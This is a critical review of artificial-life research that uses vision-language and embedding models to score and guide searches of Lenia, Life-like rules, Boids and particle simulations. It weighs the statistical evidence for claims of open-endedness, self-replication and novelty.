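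The team also measured which parameters the caterpillar depends on. Particle Life with six colours has 36 attraction strengths and six settings for how close particles can get before they repel each other. The team varied each parameter separately and recorded how much CLIP's score for the caterpillar prompt changed. The interaction between green and yellow particles mattered most, and the team describes it as critical to the caterpillar's formation. I don't see the same problem of interpretation here, because anyone can change that one number and watch what happens to the caterpillar.

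Two smaller experiments also used CLIP to measure something already visible. In one, the team blended the parameters of two Boids simulations in gradually changing proportions. The blends looked disordered and unlike either original, and their CLIP similarity to both originals was correspondingly low. In the other, the embedding of a Lenia run stopped changing when the pattern seemed to come to rest, so a program could use the embedding to decide when to stop the run. Both uses are reasonable, but they are easier than deciding which of several million unknown results to keep.

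### Ranking every Life-like rule

For the open-endedness experiment, Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 Life-like rules on a 64 × 64 grid, with between 5 and 40 per cent of cells alive at the start. They ran each rule 256 times for 2,048 steps and used CLIP to embed 32 frames from each run, about 2.1 billion images in total. Because they tried every rule, they could not miss a good one through bad luck in the search.

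Conway's Game of Life ranked in the top 5 per cent of 262,144 rules, where lower scores mean more novelty and rank higher. As many as 13,000 other rules may therefore have scored better.

This result is only mildly encouraging because it concerns a single rule, the Game of Life, and a score unrelated to interestingness would still put any given rule in the top 5 per cent one time in 20. The Game of Life is also the rule whose images are most likely to have been in CLIP's training data. Checking how several other well-studied rules rank, such as HighLife, would be a stronger test.

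Sakana AI describes the leading rules as "more open-ended and expressive" than the Game of Life. "More open-ended" restates the score, but the experiment did not test whether the rules are more expressive. The Game of Life is famous because people have found travelling patterns in it and built computers in it, including one that runs the Game of Life itself. Those computers depend on carefully arranged starting patterns, whereas ASAL used random ones. The leading rules may allow similar constructions, but confirming that would require building them.

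The rules themselves are not new. Yin notes that Eppstein had already classified roughly half of the 262,144 rules by how their patterns grow and decay, and that Turney had computed behavioural features for all of them. ASAL's contribution is the ranking, so its value depends on whether a high rank is meaningful.

Kumar and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that foundation-model judgments of interestingness work in artificial life. One is their observation that the leading rules produce patterns that neither settle down nor explode. They place these rules at the "edge of chaos", the boundary between orderly and chaotic behaviour. This property is relevant, but they judged it from the images.

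They also trace the paths of three rules through CLIP's embedding space. One is the Game of Life, and the other two were chosen for novelty, measured in CLIP's embeddings for one and in raw pixels for the other. The pixel-based choice converges, while the CLIP-based choice keeps spreading out, even more than the Game of Life does. This comparison is circular, because the search picked the CLIP-based rule for how much its frames spread out in CLIP's space.

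Finally, they map all the rules with UMAP, which flattens embeddings into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The most open-ended rules form a small, separate cluster. CLIP supplied both the positions and the scores, so the map does not independently confirm the ranking. But it suggests that the top-ranked rules end in similar-looking images. If so, those rules may produce only a few distinct kinds of world.

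The paper argues that an image sequence novel to CLIP will also be novel to a human observer, because CLIP's representations are related to ours, but it does not test this on people. Yin later found a correlation of only −0.002 between ASAL's scores and self-replication, which is a property of the rules themselves.

Kumar and colleagues report the open-endedness search only for the Life-like rules, not for Lenia or Boids, the substrates in which they claim to have found new lifeforms. The main test of the open-endedness score therefore used black and white grids, in a family of rules small enough to check completely.

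Sakana AI reports open-ended simulations in Particle Life++, a variant of Particle Life in which particles can change colour during a run. A particle's colour determines what attracts it, so colour changes allow new kinds of interaction. They also alter the image directly, so a run could score well partly because its colours changed.

### Mapping Lenia and Boids

The illumination search ran for 100,000 rounds, tried 3.2 million new simulations and kept a population of 8,192. Kumar and colleagues report many previously unseen lifeforms in Lenia "resembling cells and bacteria". In Boids, the search rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake, circle or bunch together.

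The search rediscovered flocking, the behaviour Boids was designed to produce, although nobody had specified it as a target. This is good evidence that the method can find real behaviour, because a search that collected only meaningless variations would probably have missed it.

The claim that ASAL found previously unseen patterns in Lenia is harder to assess. Almost any new combination of Lenia's 3,117 parameters will produce a pattern that nobody has seen in exactly that form, so "previously unseen" has to mean more than that to be worth claiming. Counting the ASAL patterns that fit none of Chan's 18 families of Lenia species would give the claim a definite meaning, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

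The team also gave the search a head start by centring the Lenia search space on an organism that Chan had published in 2020 and limiting the rule's parameters to keep the simulations stable. All 8,192 members of the population began at zero, the centre of that space, which in effect made them copies of Chan's organism. They could change a great deal over 100,000 rounds, so the final patterns need not resemble it closely. But most random Lenia settings produce nothing worth keeping, and starting from Chan's organism meant that ASAL did not have to find a living pattern first.

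The resemblance to cells and bacteria is not evidence of novelty either. Chan noted a similar resemblance in 2018, so a search that finds more such patterns has found what Lenia was already known to produce. Their presence in ASAL's collection has at least two possible explanations. Lenia may simply produce rounded, soft-edged shapes whichever judge is used. Or CLIP may separate these shapes especially well because it was trained on many captioned pictures of microbes, in which case the search would keep more of them than of equally varied patterns that resemble nothing on Earth. An illumination search using a judge trained without any data on microbes could help distinguish between these explanations.

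Kumar and colleagues seem comfortable using resemblance as a guide. They suggest extending the approach to physics by looking for rules whose structures a foundation model "considers natural". That criterion would suit a search for a model of our own universe, but it would be an odd way to explore physics unlike ours.

It is also unclear how many of the new Lenia forms would last. ASAL's Lenia runs stop after 256 steps, and the search compares still images. Cvjetko and colleagues wait 5,000 steps before accepting a pattern as a soliton. Some of ASAL's patterns may have been about to dissolve when the run ended.

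The published atlases make the collections look more varied than they are. To draw one, the team flattened the embeddings into a map with UMAP, divided the map into a grid, and displayed the simulation nearest to each grid point. A thousand near-identical patterns in one corner would take up no more room than a few unusual ones elsewhere. This is a sensible way to show a collection's range, but readers can't use it to judge how common the unusual patterns are. The atlases include some randomly sampled simulations for comparison, but without a count or a measurement.

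### Comparing embeddings by eye

Kumar and colleagues repeated the Lenia and Boids illumination searches with DINOv2 and with raw pixels in place of CLIP to test how much the choice of representation matters. From looking at the resulting images, they concluded that CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 at producing diversity that looks meaningful to people, and that both were clearly better than pixels. One caption calls the advantage over pixels significant, but the paper gives no statistical test.

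The advantage over pixels is believable. Moving a creature a short distance changes a large share of the pixels, so a pixel-based search can fill its collection with the same creature in different places. However, this also makes raw pixels a weak baseline.

A tougher baseline would be a network trained on images from the substrate itself, like the one Reinke and colleagues used to search Lenia in 2019. Kumar and colleagues argue that such a network may not learn human-like representations because its training images are not diverse enough. They may well be right, but they did not include one in their comparison. This baseline would be particularly informative in unfamiliar domains, where it would at least have relevant training data.

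The team could not have compared the collections fairly using ASAL's own diversity score, because each embedding would favour the collection made with it. For Lenia, an independent measure might be the range of masses and speeds in each collection. LeniaBreeder, an earlier search program, used mass and speed to guide its searches. Another option is to have people compare the collections without knowing which embedding was used to make each one.

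Kumar and colleagues report no such study in their revised paper of May 2025. Neither the abstract of the version published that year in the journal *Artificial Life* nor the abstract of Kumar's MIT thesis mentions human raters or added controls. The comparison therefore shows only that the researchers who ran the searches found the collections produced with two large vision models more appealing than those produced with pixels. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader remark that the choice of foundation model does not seem to matter much.

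### ZapGPT

*ZapGPT* (Le, Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a project at the University of Vermont and Tufts University, compared a model's scores with a measurement. The project simulated 50 circular cells in a square box. A small neural network turned a written instruction into a grid of forces that pushed the cells for 500 steps. A vision-language model from Mistral then rated how well the final image matched the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evolutionary algorithm kept the networks with the highest ratings.

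Only the small network evolved; the Mistral model was an off-the-shelf product with no training on the simulation, so its ratings had to rely on its earlier training on pictures and words. The instruction was always "form a cluster", so the model was never asked to judge what was interesting.

Le and colleagues then measured the average distance between cells, which the Mistral model had never received. They took the networks with the best and worst final ratings at each of three grid sizes and ran each one 30 times. The best-rated networks reliably brought the cells closer together, while the worst-rated ones had little or no consistent effect. This is evidence that a general-purpose model can judge a simple arrangement in a simulation it was not trained on. However, comparing only the extremes makes the test easier, and clusters of dots are a familiar subject.

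The team also gave the best network eight instructions that it had not met during its evolution. Each row below averages 30 runs.

| Instruction | Mistral's rating | Did the average distance change as instructed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you organize the objects into one cluster" | 0.950 | Yes |
| "Clustering" | 0.920 | Yes |
| "Assemble the cells" | 0.897 | Yes |
| "Bring all agents into a cluster" | 0.673 | Yes |
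| "Could the objects be scattered away" | 0.937 | Yes |
| "Drift apart from one another" | 0.927 | No |
| "Scattering" | 0.767 | Yes |
| "Scatter apart" | 0.692 | Yes |

The one instruction that failed the distance test got the third-highest rating of the eight. Le and colleagues point out that the walls of the box limit how far the cells can spread, and that the cells often gather in corners and along edges, so average distance is an imperfect measure of scattering.

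Another possible explanation is that the cells were already scattered, because they start in random positions. The Mistral model saw only the final image, so it might have given a high rating for "Drift apart from one another" even to a network that did nothing. Rating the starting images against the same instruction would test this. Le and colleagues instead tested whether the ratings were above 0.5, but there is no reason to expect an idle network to score 0.5.

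*Giving Simulated Cells a Voice* (Le, Erikson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which the model had an easier task. This version used a smaller vision-language model, Moondream2, and restricted its answers to "Clustering" or "Scattering". The researchers first tested the model on artificial plots of both behaviours. During the search, one of the images it received was a graph of the average distance between cells over time, a measure the researchers had chosen in advance, so for that part of the score it only had to tell whether a line went up or down.

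They were also wary of replacing this setup with free-form comparison of texts. They warned that some embedding methods might rate the instruction "form a cluster" as similar to a model's description of the result as "cells are spreading out", because both are about how cells are arranged.

The same line of work has since moved to living tissue. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) studies archived recordings of xenobots, small moving structures made of frog cells, after a single electrical pulse. According to the paper, before researchers turn to language, they must measure the outcomes reliably and separate behaviour that depends on the pulse from behaviour that is equally common without it. In the simulated box, the same precaution would mean checking how scattered the cells look without an instruction to scatter.

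## Do the scores track self-replication?

Most of the evidence for ASAL's open-endedness score comes from CLIP itself or from people looking at pictures. In a census published in March 2026, Don Yin instead used only the cells on the grid to test all 262,144 Life-like rules for patterns that multiply. The results were unrelated to ASAL's scores for the same rules.

### Three tests for copying

The census starts with a screen that needs little compute. A program fills a 64 × 64 grid at random, once with 15 per cent of cells alive and once with 35 per cent, and runs the rule for 256 steps. Every 64 steps it divides the live cells into connected clumps and gives each clump a code that ignores rotation and reflection. It flags the rule if the number of clumps keeps rising over at least three snapshots, or if the same shape of two or more cells turns up at least three times. Two stricter tests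 follow, and HighLife, which has a small self-copying pattern, passes all three.

| Tier | Requirement | HighLife | Rules that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patterns multiply within 256 steps | 1 pattern becomes 10 in 112 steps | 20,152 of 262,144 (7.69%) |
| 2 | Patterns multiply in a run of 512 steps | 13 patterns after 160 steps | 978 of 1,000 tested |
| 3 | A pattern copies itself alone on an empty grid, and deleting a single cell stops the copying in at least half of ten trials | The seed becomes 8 patterns, but only 1 remains if it loses a cell | 203 of 978 tested (20.8%) |

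Yin applied tier 1 to every rule and the other tiers to samples. Multiplying the pass rates gives 0.0769 × 0.978 × 0.208 ≈ 0.0156, so an estimated 1.56 per cent of Life-like rules, or about 4,100, contain a replicator whose structure is causally necessary for the copying.

That figure excludes many rules that might count as self-replicating. In 571 of the 978 rules, a pattern copied itself alone on an empty grid but was excluded because it usually still did so after losing a cell. This criterion seems odd, since organisms also survive small injuries. Counting these rules would raise the estimate to about 6 per cent.

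Some robust copying is trivial, however. Under the rule B1357/S1357, a cell is alive at the next step exactly when an odd number of its neighbours are alive now. Every starting pattern turns into eight copies of itself because of the arithmetic of odd and even numbers. Deleting a cell produces a different pattern, which also turns into eight copies of itself.

In another 119 rules, patterns multiplied from random starts but not from a lone seed. Yin compares this behavior to that reported in *Rethinking Self-Replication* (Hintze and Bohm, 2025), which presents causal evidence that several separate components can replicate together in a cellular automaton called the Outlier. Tier 3 also excludes this kind of replication.

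### Reading a correlation of −0.002

Yin's main result is a rank correlation of −0.002 between the tier 1 label and ASAL's score, with a p-value of 0.24. Rank correlations usually run from −1 to 1, but this one could not. The label has only two values and 92 per cent of rules share one of them, so no score can match its order exactly. If a share p of the rules pass and a score places all of them ahead of the rest, the correlation is

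√(3p(1 − p)) = √(3 × 0.0769 × 0.9231) ≈ 0.46.

A perfect score would therefore have a correlation of only 0.46. Randomly shuffled scores would typically have a correlation of about ±0.002 (1/√262,144). Yin's result is about that size, and the p-value means that unrelated scores would have a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time.

The AUC is another way to express the result. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen rule that passes tier 1 above a randomly chosen rule that fails. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. A correlation of 0.002 in either direction corresponds to an AUC of 0.498 or 0.502.

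Yin concludes that self-replication is "independent of CLIP-based visual open-endedness", which slightly overstates the result. A correlation near zero rules out a steady trend, but replicating rules could still cluster in the middle of ASAL's ranking and be scarce at both ends. The correlation could also miss an excess of replicators at the top of the ranking, which is the only part a search uses. If the two measures were unrelated, about 200 of ASAL's best 2,621 rules (the top 1 per cent) should pass tier 1. If 400 passed, that would matter to anyone using ASAL to look for replicators, but it would shift the overall correlation by only about 0.005. Yin does not report how many did.

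The Game of Life passes tier 1 and ranks in ASAL's top 5 per cent, but about 1,000 rules would do both by chance. Individual rules like this are therefore weak evidence that the score tracks self-replication.

### A measurement that does predict copying

Approximate conservation of live cells was the best predictor of tier 1 status. Yin measured it as the average change in the number of live cells from one step to the next, divided by grid size, so a lower value means closer conservation. In samples of 300 rules each, the average was 0.21 for rules that passed tier 1 and 0.345 for rules that failed.

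A statistical model that combined conservation with four other measures reached an AUC of 0.85, with conservation weighted most heavily. The other measures were the share of a rule's conditions that produce a live cell, how readily live cells appear in empty space, how disordered the grid is, and how strongly neighbouring cells depend on one another. The heavy weight on conservation is consistent with Flow-Lenia, where exact conservation of mass makes compact patterns common.

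Comparing 0.85 with 0.50 is a somewhat unfair test of CLIP. Yin fitted the statistical model to the replication labels, whereas ASAL's score uses a fixed formula that nobody tuned to predict replication. A fairer test would fit the same kind of model to CLIP's embeddings of the frames. If that model predicted replication well, the embeddings would contain relevant information that ASAL's formula doesn't use. If it predicted poorly, the problem would more likely be CLIP or the choice of frames.

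"Approximate conservation" also overstates how stable the cell count is. An average change of 0.21 on a grid of 4,096 cells is about 860 cells per step, more than the roughly 614 that were alive at the start. Half of all Life-like rules bring a cell to life when it has no live neighbours, so empty space fills in one step, and under many of these rules it empties again in the next. This flashing may explain part of the average change. It causes huge swings in the cell count and leaves no steady background against which to count copies. The measure may succeed partly because it separates flashing rules from the rest.

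Yin reports that the difference in conservation remains when comparing rules with similar density and background stability. But the effect size and p-value for this check are identical to those of the original comparison, and Yin doesn't explain why. I would not put much weight on the check without an explanation.

Kumar and colleagues judged from images that ASAL's leading rules lie at the "edge of chaos". In the census, Yin measured chaos by flipping one cell and recording how fast the difference between the altered and original grids grew. A growth factor of 1 per step marks the edge. Rules that passed tier 1 averaged 1.81 and rules that failed averaged 1.39, so both groups were on the chaotic side. Applying the same measurement to ASAL's leading rules would show whether they lie at the edge.

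### How much the noisy label matters

Tier 1 is the only label that Yin compared with ASAL, and it is the least reliable of the three. Its screen doesn't require one pattern to have produced another, so small stable shapes that form repeatedly from random debris could be enough to pass. This may be how the Game of Life passed, because its known self-replicators are far too large for a 64 × 64 grid.

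A larger problem is that the tier 1 result depends heavily on how long each rule is run. In a robustness check, Yin reran 2,500 rules that had passed tier 1 and 2,500 that had failed, keeping the census settings but extending the run to 512 steps. The longer run flagged 99.9 per cent of the passes, but also 66 per cent of the failures. If the sampled failures are typical, it would flag nearly 70 per cent of all Life-like rules instead of 7.69 per cent. A stricter threshold cut the share of failures flagged to 40 per cent.

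Yin calls the newly flagged rules false positives, but some may instead produce patterns that multiply too slowly for a run of 256 steps. Either way, the check undermines tier 2, which applies the same criterion over the same 512 steps. Its 97.8 per cent pass rate is weak confirmation if two-thirds of the supposed non-replicators would also pass.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the missing correlation. Random errors in a label weaken a correlation, but with 262,144 rules even a greatly weakened one would be detectable. Suppose ASAL's score ranked every tier 3 replicator above every other rule and otherwise ranked rules at random. If all those replicators had passed tier 1, the correlation with the tier 1 label would still be about 0.09. If the score ranked a tier 3 replicator above another rule only 60 per cent of the time, the correlation would be about 0.02, ten times what chance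 typically produces.

This makes a strong link between ASAL's score and strict self-replication unlikely, but non-random errors could still hide one. For example, rules that leave motionless debris might pass tier 1 by mistake and also get low ASAL scores, cancelling out a real preference for replicators. Yin could check this with existing data, because the census has tier 3 results for 978 rules, enough to distinguish a 60 per cent preference clearly from chance.

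ASAL's runs are also eight times as long as the census runs, at 2,048 steps. If ASAL's 32 frames are evenly spaced, only about four come from the period Yin examined. The open-endedness score of a replicator that fills the small grid within a few hundred steps would depend mostly on what happens in the crowded grid afterwards.

### Should the score have found replicators?

Kumar and colleagues did not design the open-endedness score to find self-replication. Copying produces more of the same thing, so replicators might even score below average on a measure of novelty. They list self-replication among the behaviours that researchers struggle to design by hand, but their example of one cell followed by two came from written prompts.

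Self-replication is also only one lifelike property, and a limited one. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) distinguishes it from self-reproduction, in which the copies can vary. Natural selection needs that variation, so a rule whose patterns only make perfect copies could pass all three of Yin's tiers without any evolution. According to the paper, the evoloops of 1999 were the first cellular automata to show true Darwinian evolution.

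ASAL's highest-scoring rules could still be interesting in some other way, but Yin's result counts against using the score as a general detector of lifelike behaviour, so anyone looking for replicators will have to test for them directly.

### Other independent measures

Self-replication is a narrow test, so comparisons with broader measures of complexity or evolution would be valuable. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* reports that ASAL++ raised open-endedness by an average of 0.009, on a version of the score where higher means more novel. But that score is calculated from CLIP embeddings, so the gain is not independent evidence.

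*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) guides its search with measures of complexity and evolutionary activity. In the literature it draws on, measures of evolutionary activity are meant to count adaptive changes while filtering out neutral drift, meaning changes that bring no advantage. This search would be a good comparison for ASAL. Researchers could run both on Flow-Lenia with the same computing budget and score the worlds each one finds with the other's measure. If ASAL's worlds also showed high evolutionary activity, that would be much better evidence than another CLIP score.

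Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, come closer to a direct comparison. Their formula looks at how differently the parts of a simulation behave and how that variety changes over time. It first records how each cell or particle changes during a short window, then measures how much these records differ from one another. If a share p of the parts behave in one way and the rest in another, the variety is

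2p(1 − p) × the distance between the two behaviours.

The formula then averages the variety over longer and longer windows. The final score is high if the averaging keeps changing the result, which happens when the variety rises and falls on several timescales. A constant mixture of behaviours scores zero. In tests on artificial examples, motionless particles scored zero, a single drifting blob scored almost zero, and a blob that split into groups with different motions scored highest.

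Akhtyrchenko and colleagues used this formula to rank all 262,144 Life-like rules. An ASAL ranking of the same rules already exists, so a first comparison would need little more than the two lists. The team leaves the comparison with neural-network scores to later work and describes preliminary runs as inconclusive. They also drop a planned claim that worlds chosen by the formula are about as ecologically rich as those chosen by such scores, because they found no workable way to measure this.

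Even this project uses a pretrained image model for part of its validation, though not in the formula itself. To test whether varied states in Flow-Lenia lead to more varied futures, the team had to measure how different two futures were. Pixel comparisons do this poorly, so the team compared image embeddings, as ASAL does. They warn that pictures of cellular automata and sparse particles may be unlike the images such a model was trained on.

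*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of measure in a single search. It evolves 30 worlds at a time, each containing several neural cellular automata that compete for territory. Half of a world's score measures how much the territory held by each automaton over time differs from the same record in earlier worlds. The other half measures how far the world's DINOv2 embeddings are from those of the other current worlds.

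The team then checked worlds with seven competitors using two measures that were not part of the score. Several competitors coexisted in essentially every frame. "Effective complexity", which is zero for both a uniform grid and pure noise, averaged 0.21. The team also reports clusters that replicate by shedding groups of cells that settle elsewhere.

It is unclear how much DINOv2 contributed, because Berdica and colleagues did not run the search with each half of the score alone. The territory half may have contributed most, particularly to coexistence, since it is built from measurements of who holds what territory. They acknowledge that DINOv2 may bias what counts as novel towards natural images. The replication claim is based on pictures of the clusters, and a test like Yin's third tier would provide stronger evidence.

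## What happens when the model also sets the goals?

In ASAL, people decide what the search should aim for. Two systems from September 2025 leave part of that decision to a vision-language model, which receives pictures of what the simulation has produced and writes the next target in words. CLIP then scores how well new simulations match the target.

Letting the model set the goals could help in an unfamiliar domain. A model that responds to the pictures could pick out an odd form and ask for more of it, which nobody can do with a prompt written in advance. But the model has to put the target into words, and it learned those words from descriptions of other things.

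### ASAL++

ASAL++ begins with a prompt from a person, such as "a caterpillar". ASAL spends 2,000 steps searching Lenia for a simulation that CLIP rates as a good match. The program then passes a video of the best one to a small, four-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 and prompts it for the next target. ASAL searches again, starting from the simulation parameters it just found, and the cycle repeats.

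The system has two variants. In Evolved Supervised Targets, ASAL optimizes for only the newest target, and Gemma-3 receives only that target and the video. In Evolved Temporal Targets, ASAL optimizes for the whole list in order, with the newest target at the end of the run, and Gemma-3 receives the full list too. Each added target reduces the weight of the others, and by the eighth round the newest accounts for only about an eighth of the score.

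ASAL++ ran both variants from nine starting prompts, for eight rounds each. Its version of the open-endedness score measures novelty as one minus ASAL's similarity to the closest earlier frame, so higher means more novel. The table gives the change from the first round, which is ordinary ASAL, to the last.

| Starting prompt | Change, newest target only | Change, whole list |
|---|---|---|
| an extraterrestrial life | +0.027 | −0.0001 |
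| a caterpillar | +0.023 | +0.014 |
| a pepperoni pizza | +0.017 | +0.018 |
| a monkey | +0.016 | +0.005 |
| a flower | +0.012 | +0.004 |
| a fungus | +0.004 | −0.020 |
| the garden of eden | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| a slime mould | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| a microbe | −0.012 | −0.003 |
| **Mean** | **+0.009 ± 0.004** | **+0.002 ± 0.004** |

Pursuing the whole list made no detectable difference, though pursuing only the newest target may have helped slightly. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* describes the gain of 0.009 as more than two standard deviations above zero, but the ± figure is a standard error from only nine runs. A t-test on the nine changes gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

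The gain is also small in absolute terms. The average score was about 0.05, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 18 degrees between a frame's embedding and its closest earlier match. An extra 0.009 widens the angle by less than two degrees.

It isn't clear that Gemma-3's suggestions caused the gain. By the last round, the search had run for 16,000 steps in total, compared with 2,000 at the first measurement, and the team found that a longer search for "a caterpillar" gave a much better caterpillar. The paper doesn't report two obvious controls: spending all 16,000 steps on the original prompt, and drawing the new prompts at random from a dictionary.

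The starting prompts that name microbes or fungi did worst. Under the newest-target variant, "a microbe", "a slime mould" and "a fungus" changed by −0.003 on average, and the other six by +0.016. This may be because Gemma-3 steers every run towards the same sort of microscopic scene, so runs that start there have little room to change. Nine runs are too few to confirm this explanation, but the prompts Gemma-3 wrote are consistent with it.

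The score also compares only frames within a single simulation, whereas the loop is meant to make each round's simulation different from the previous round's. The team judged that difference by eye. They describe the newest-target runs as jumping between distinct forms. In the run that began with "an extraterrestrial life", a purple glider appeared in the first round and was gone by the second. The whole-list runs were more coherent, and one went from a microbe to clusters to "microbe motility". Comparing embeddings across rounds would have been easy and would have tested the claim more directly.

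### From pizza to bioluminescence

The team report a general bias towards the vocabulary of biology and cellular automata. For example, Gemma-3 proposed "pulsating bioluminescence" when the starting prompt was "a pepperoni pizza". When the starting prompt was "a flower", the whole-list variant ended with the word "fragment" four rounds in a row, although its instructions asked for something "significantly different from the past" and told it to be bold and creative.

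They conjecture that Gemma-3's training data included material connecting Lenia with biology or cellular automata. If so, the problem here is that Lenia is too familiar. A model trained on descriptions of Lenia's "creatures" would tend to generate goals that call for creatures, leading the search back to what Lenia's admirers have already written about.

Gemma-3 might instead have called the Lenia pizza bioluminescent because it looked that way, even if the model had never seen Lenia in training. The paper notes elsewhere that Lenia favours circular patterns, so a pizza made in it would be a soft-edged disc with smaller discs inside, much like a cell.

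The wording of the request alone could also explain the bias. In the whole-list variant, the instruction tells Gemma-3 that it is watching an "artificial life simulation", calls the earlier prompts "ecological niches", and asks for "interesting lifelike behaviour". A person who read that instruction without seeing the simulation would probably suggest something biological too.

The wording of the instruction may matter more than the video. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered pictures, including animals with an extra leg, and found that they gave the memorised answer 75.7 per cent of the time. The image-processing part of the model had registered the alteration, but the language part overrode it. Running ASAL++ with a blank video, and again with an instruction that doesn't mention life, would show how much the video and the wording each contribute to the biological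 vocabulary.

Loops between two models can also drift on subjects other than biology. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, and repeated this 100 times. All 700 runs started from deliberately varied prompts and converged on 12 stock themes, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. When they swapped models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how far the content moved at each step, and the choice of drawing model explained 0.2 per cent.

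That result gives reason to suspect the language side of ASAL++, but the two setups are only loosely comparable. Hintze and colleagues asked only for descriptions, whereas ASAL++ prompts for something new. Their four image generators were also very similar, and any of them could draw a lighthouse. Lenia can't draw one, so it restricts the pictures far more than a change of image generator would.

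ASAL++ did get more variety by asking Gemma-3 for several alternative targets at each round, with more randomness in its answers, and arranging the results as a branching "tree of life". One tree also used phrases written by a second language model, such as "high energy" on one branch and "low energy" on the other, and the branches came to look quite different. Even so, the program needed a rule for when Gemma-3 failed to produce a new prompt in ten attempts.

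### Expedition & Expansion

*Expedition & Expansion* (Khajehabdollahi, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) uses model-written goals more sparingly. Its system spends most of its time on an ordinary novelty search and uses a language model to set goals only when moving to a different part of the search space.

The search takes place in Flow-Lenia, the version of Lenia that conserves mass. It begins with 1,000 random settings of 235 parameters. The program runs each one for 500 steps, embeds the final image with CLIP, and stores it in an archive. The novelty of an archive member is its average distance from its ten nearest neighbours:

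novelty(a) = the average of 1 − sim(a, b) over the ten members b closest to a.

In an expansion step, the program picks an archive member with probability proportional to the fourth power of its novelty, changes its parameters slightly, and adds the result to the archive. A member with twice the novelty of another is therefore 16 times as likely to be picked. The program uses the fourth power because distances between embeddings vary so little that picking in proportion to novelty barely improved on picking at random.

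Every 50 iterations, the program makes an expedition instead:

1. It draws a sample of images from the archive, favouring novel ones, and gives them to OpenAI's o4-mini with a list of all previous goals.
2. o4-mini looks for what the images share and what sets some of them apart, considers what might lie just beyond them, and writes a goal of 5 to 15 words.
3. CLIP embeds the goal, and the program finds the archive member closest to it.
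4. Starting from that member, the program searches for a better match over 350 rounds of 16 candidates each.
5. It adds the final result to the archive, where later expansions can build on it.

The goals included "a photo of a jellyfish with trailing tentacles", a four-leaf clover, a yin-yang symbol and a lava lamp. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues sort them into geometric figures and natural forms. They acknowledge that the kinds of goals hardly changed during a run, and that o4-mini behaved more like a fixed generator than an explorer responding to what it had found.

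The pictures seem to have influenced only the colours. The lava lamp has red blobs and green droplets in blue fluid, the yin-yang symbol has red and blue halves with green dots, and the butterfly has red wings and green dots. Presumably o4-mini took these colours from the archive images and the subjects from its training.

These goals also bear on the pizza puzzle. Flow-Lenia's patterns look much like Lenia's, yet o4-mini's goals included lava lamps and topographic maps as well as jellyfish and neurons. If rounded shapes were enough to produce a biological vocabulary, the goals should have been more uniformly biological. This is slight evidence against Lenia's shapes as the explanation, though the two projects used different models and instructions.

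The team compared their method with three baselines: random parameters, random mutation of archive members, and novelty search without expeditions. Over 10,000 iterations, repeated five times, Expedition & Expansion produced the most diverse archive, measured by the average distance between all pairs of members. Novelty search levelled off after about 3,000 iterations, while the full method kept improving. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them. The axes are marked at 0.09 and 0.12 for CLIP and at 0.30 and 0.36 for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, so the gaps between methods appear to be in the hundredths.

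The average distance between pairs can rise even as an archive becomes less diverse. Suppose an archive lies along a line of length 1. If its members are spread evenly, the average distance between two of them is about 0.33. If half sit at each end, the average rises to 0.5, although the archive now holds only two kinds of thing. Expeditions might raise the average by adding a few remote clusters. Reinke and colleagues avoided this problem in their Lenia study by dividing the space into boxes and counting how many the search had reached.

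The comparison also gave every method the same number of iterations, although an expedition takes 350 × 16 = 5,600 simulations and an expansion takes one. The 179 expeditions in a run add up to about a million simulations, roughly a hundred times as many as novelty search used in total. The gap in computing time is narrower. At three minutes per expedition and one second per expansion, the full method took about 11 hours, long enough for novelty search to run some 40,000 iterations. More iterations may not have helped novelty search, which had already levelled off, but using the same computing differently might have, for example by running 5,600 simulations to maximise novelty directly, with no goal in words. Without that comparison, the benefit could come from periodic intensive search, whatever the target.

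### Is the novelty circular?

In ASAL++, CLIP both guides the search and provides the only measurement of the result. The evaluation is not fully circular, because the search maximises the match to a prompt, not the novelty score. Any gain in novelty is therefore a side effect, and it largely failed to appear in the whole-list variant. But the score will still overstate changes that CLIP exaggerates and omit those it misses. The team suggest adding statistical measures from other work on cellular automata.

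Expedition & Expansion is more circular, because its expansion steps choose parents directly by their CLIP novelty. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues anticipated this problem and also measured diversity with DINO, which played no part in choosing parents or matching goals.

The check was necessary, because when they favoured novel parents more strongly than the fourth power, diversity kept rising as measured by CLIP but collapsed as measured by DINO. They call this "novelty hacking", meaning that the search had found ways to change the CLIP embedding without producing images that another model would tell apart. This is the most direct evidence so far that novelty measured by the guiding model can be spurious. It also casts doubt on ASAL's collections, since neither *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* nor the original ASAL experiments include a second model's check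 of a CLIP-guided collection.

The advantage of expeditions, however, was clearest in DINO, which is good evidence that they did more than exploit quirks of CLIP. The evidence is somewhat weaker than a fresh test would provide, because the team used the DINO results when choosing how strongly to prefer novelty and how often to run expeditions. With one expedition every 200 or 300 iterations, the method did no better than novelty search in DINO and apparently worse in CLIP.

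A deeper concern is that CLIP and DINO both learned from pictures of the familiar world, so an archive of rough imitations of famous objects could score as diverse in both embeddings. A search that aims at "a photo of" a butterfly, then a sea urchin, then a clover is aiming at differences that such models represent well. Adding DINO protects against novelty that only CLIP would register, but does much less to prevent a wide range of resemblances from being mistaken for a wide range of behaviours, especially when both models receive a single still from the end of each run.

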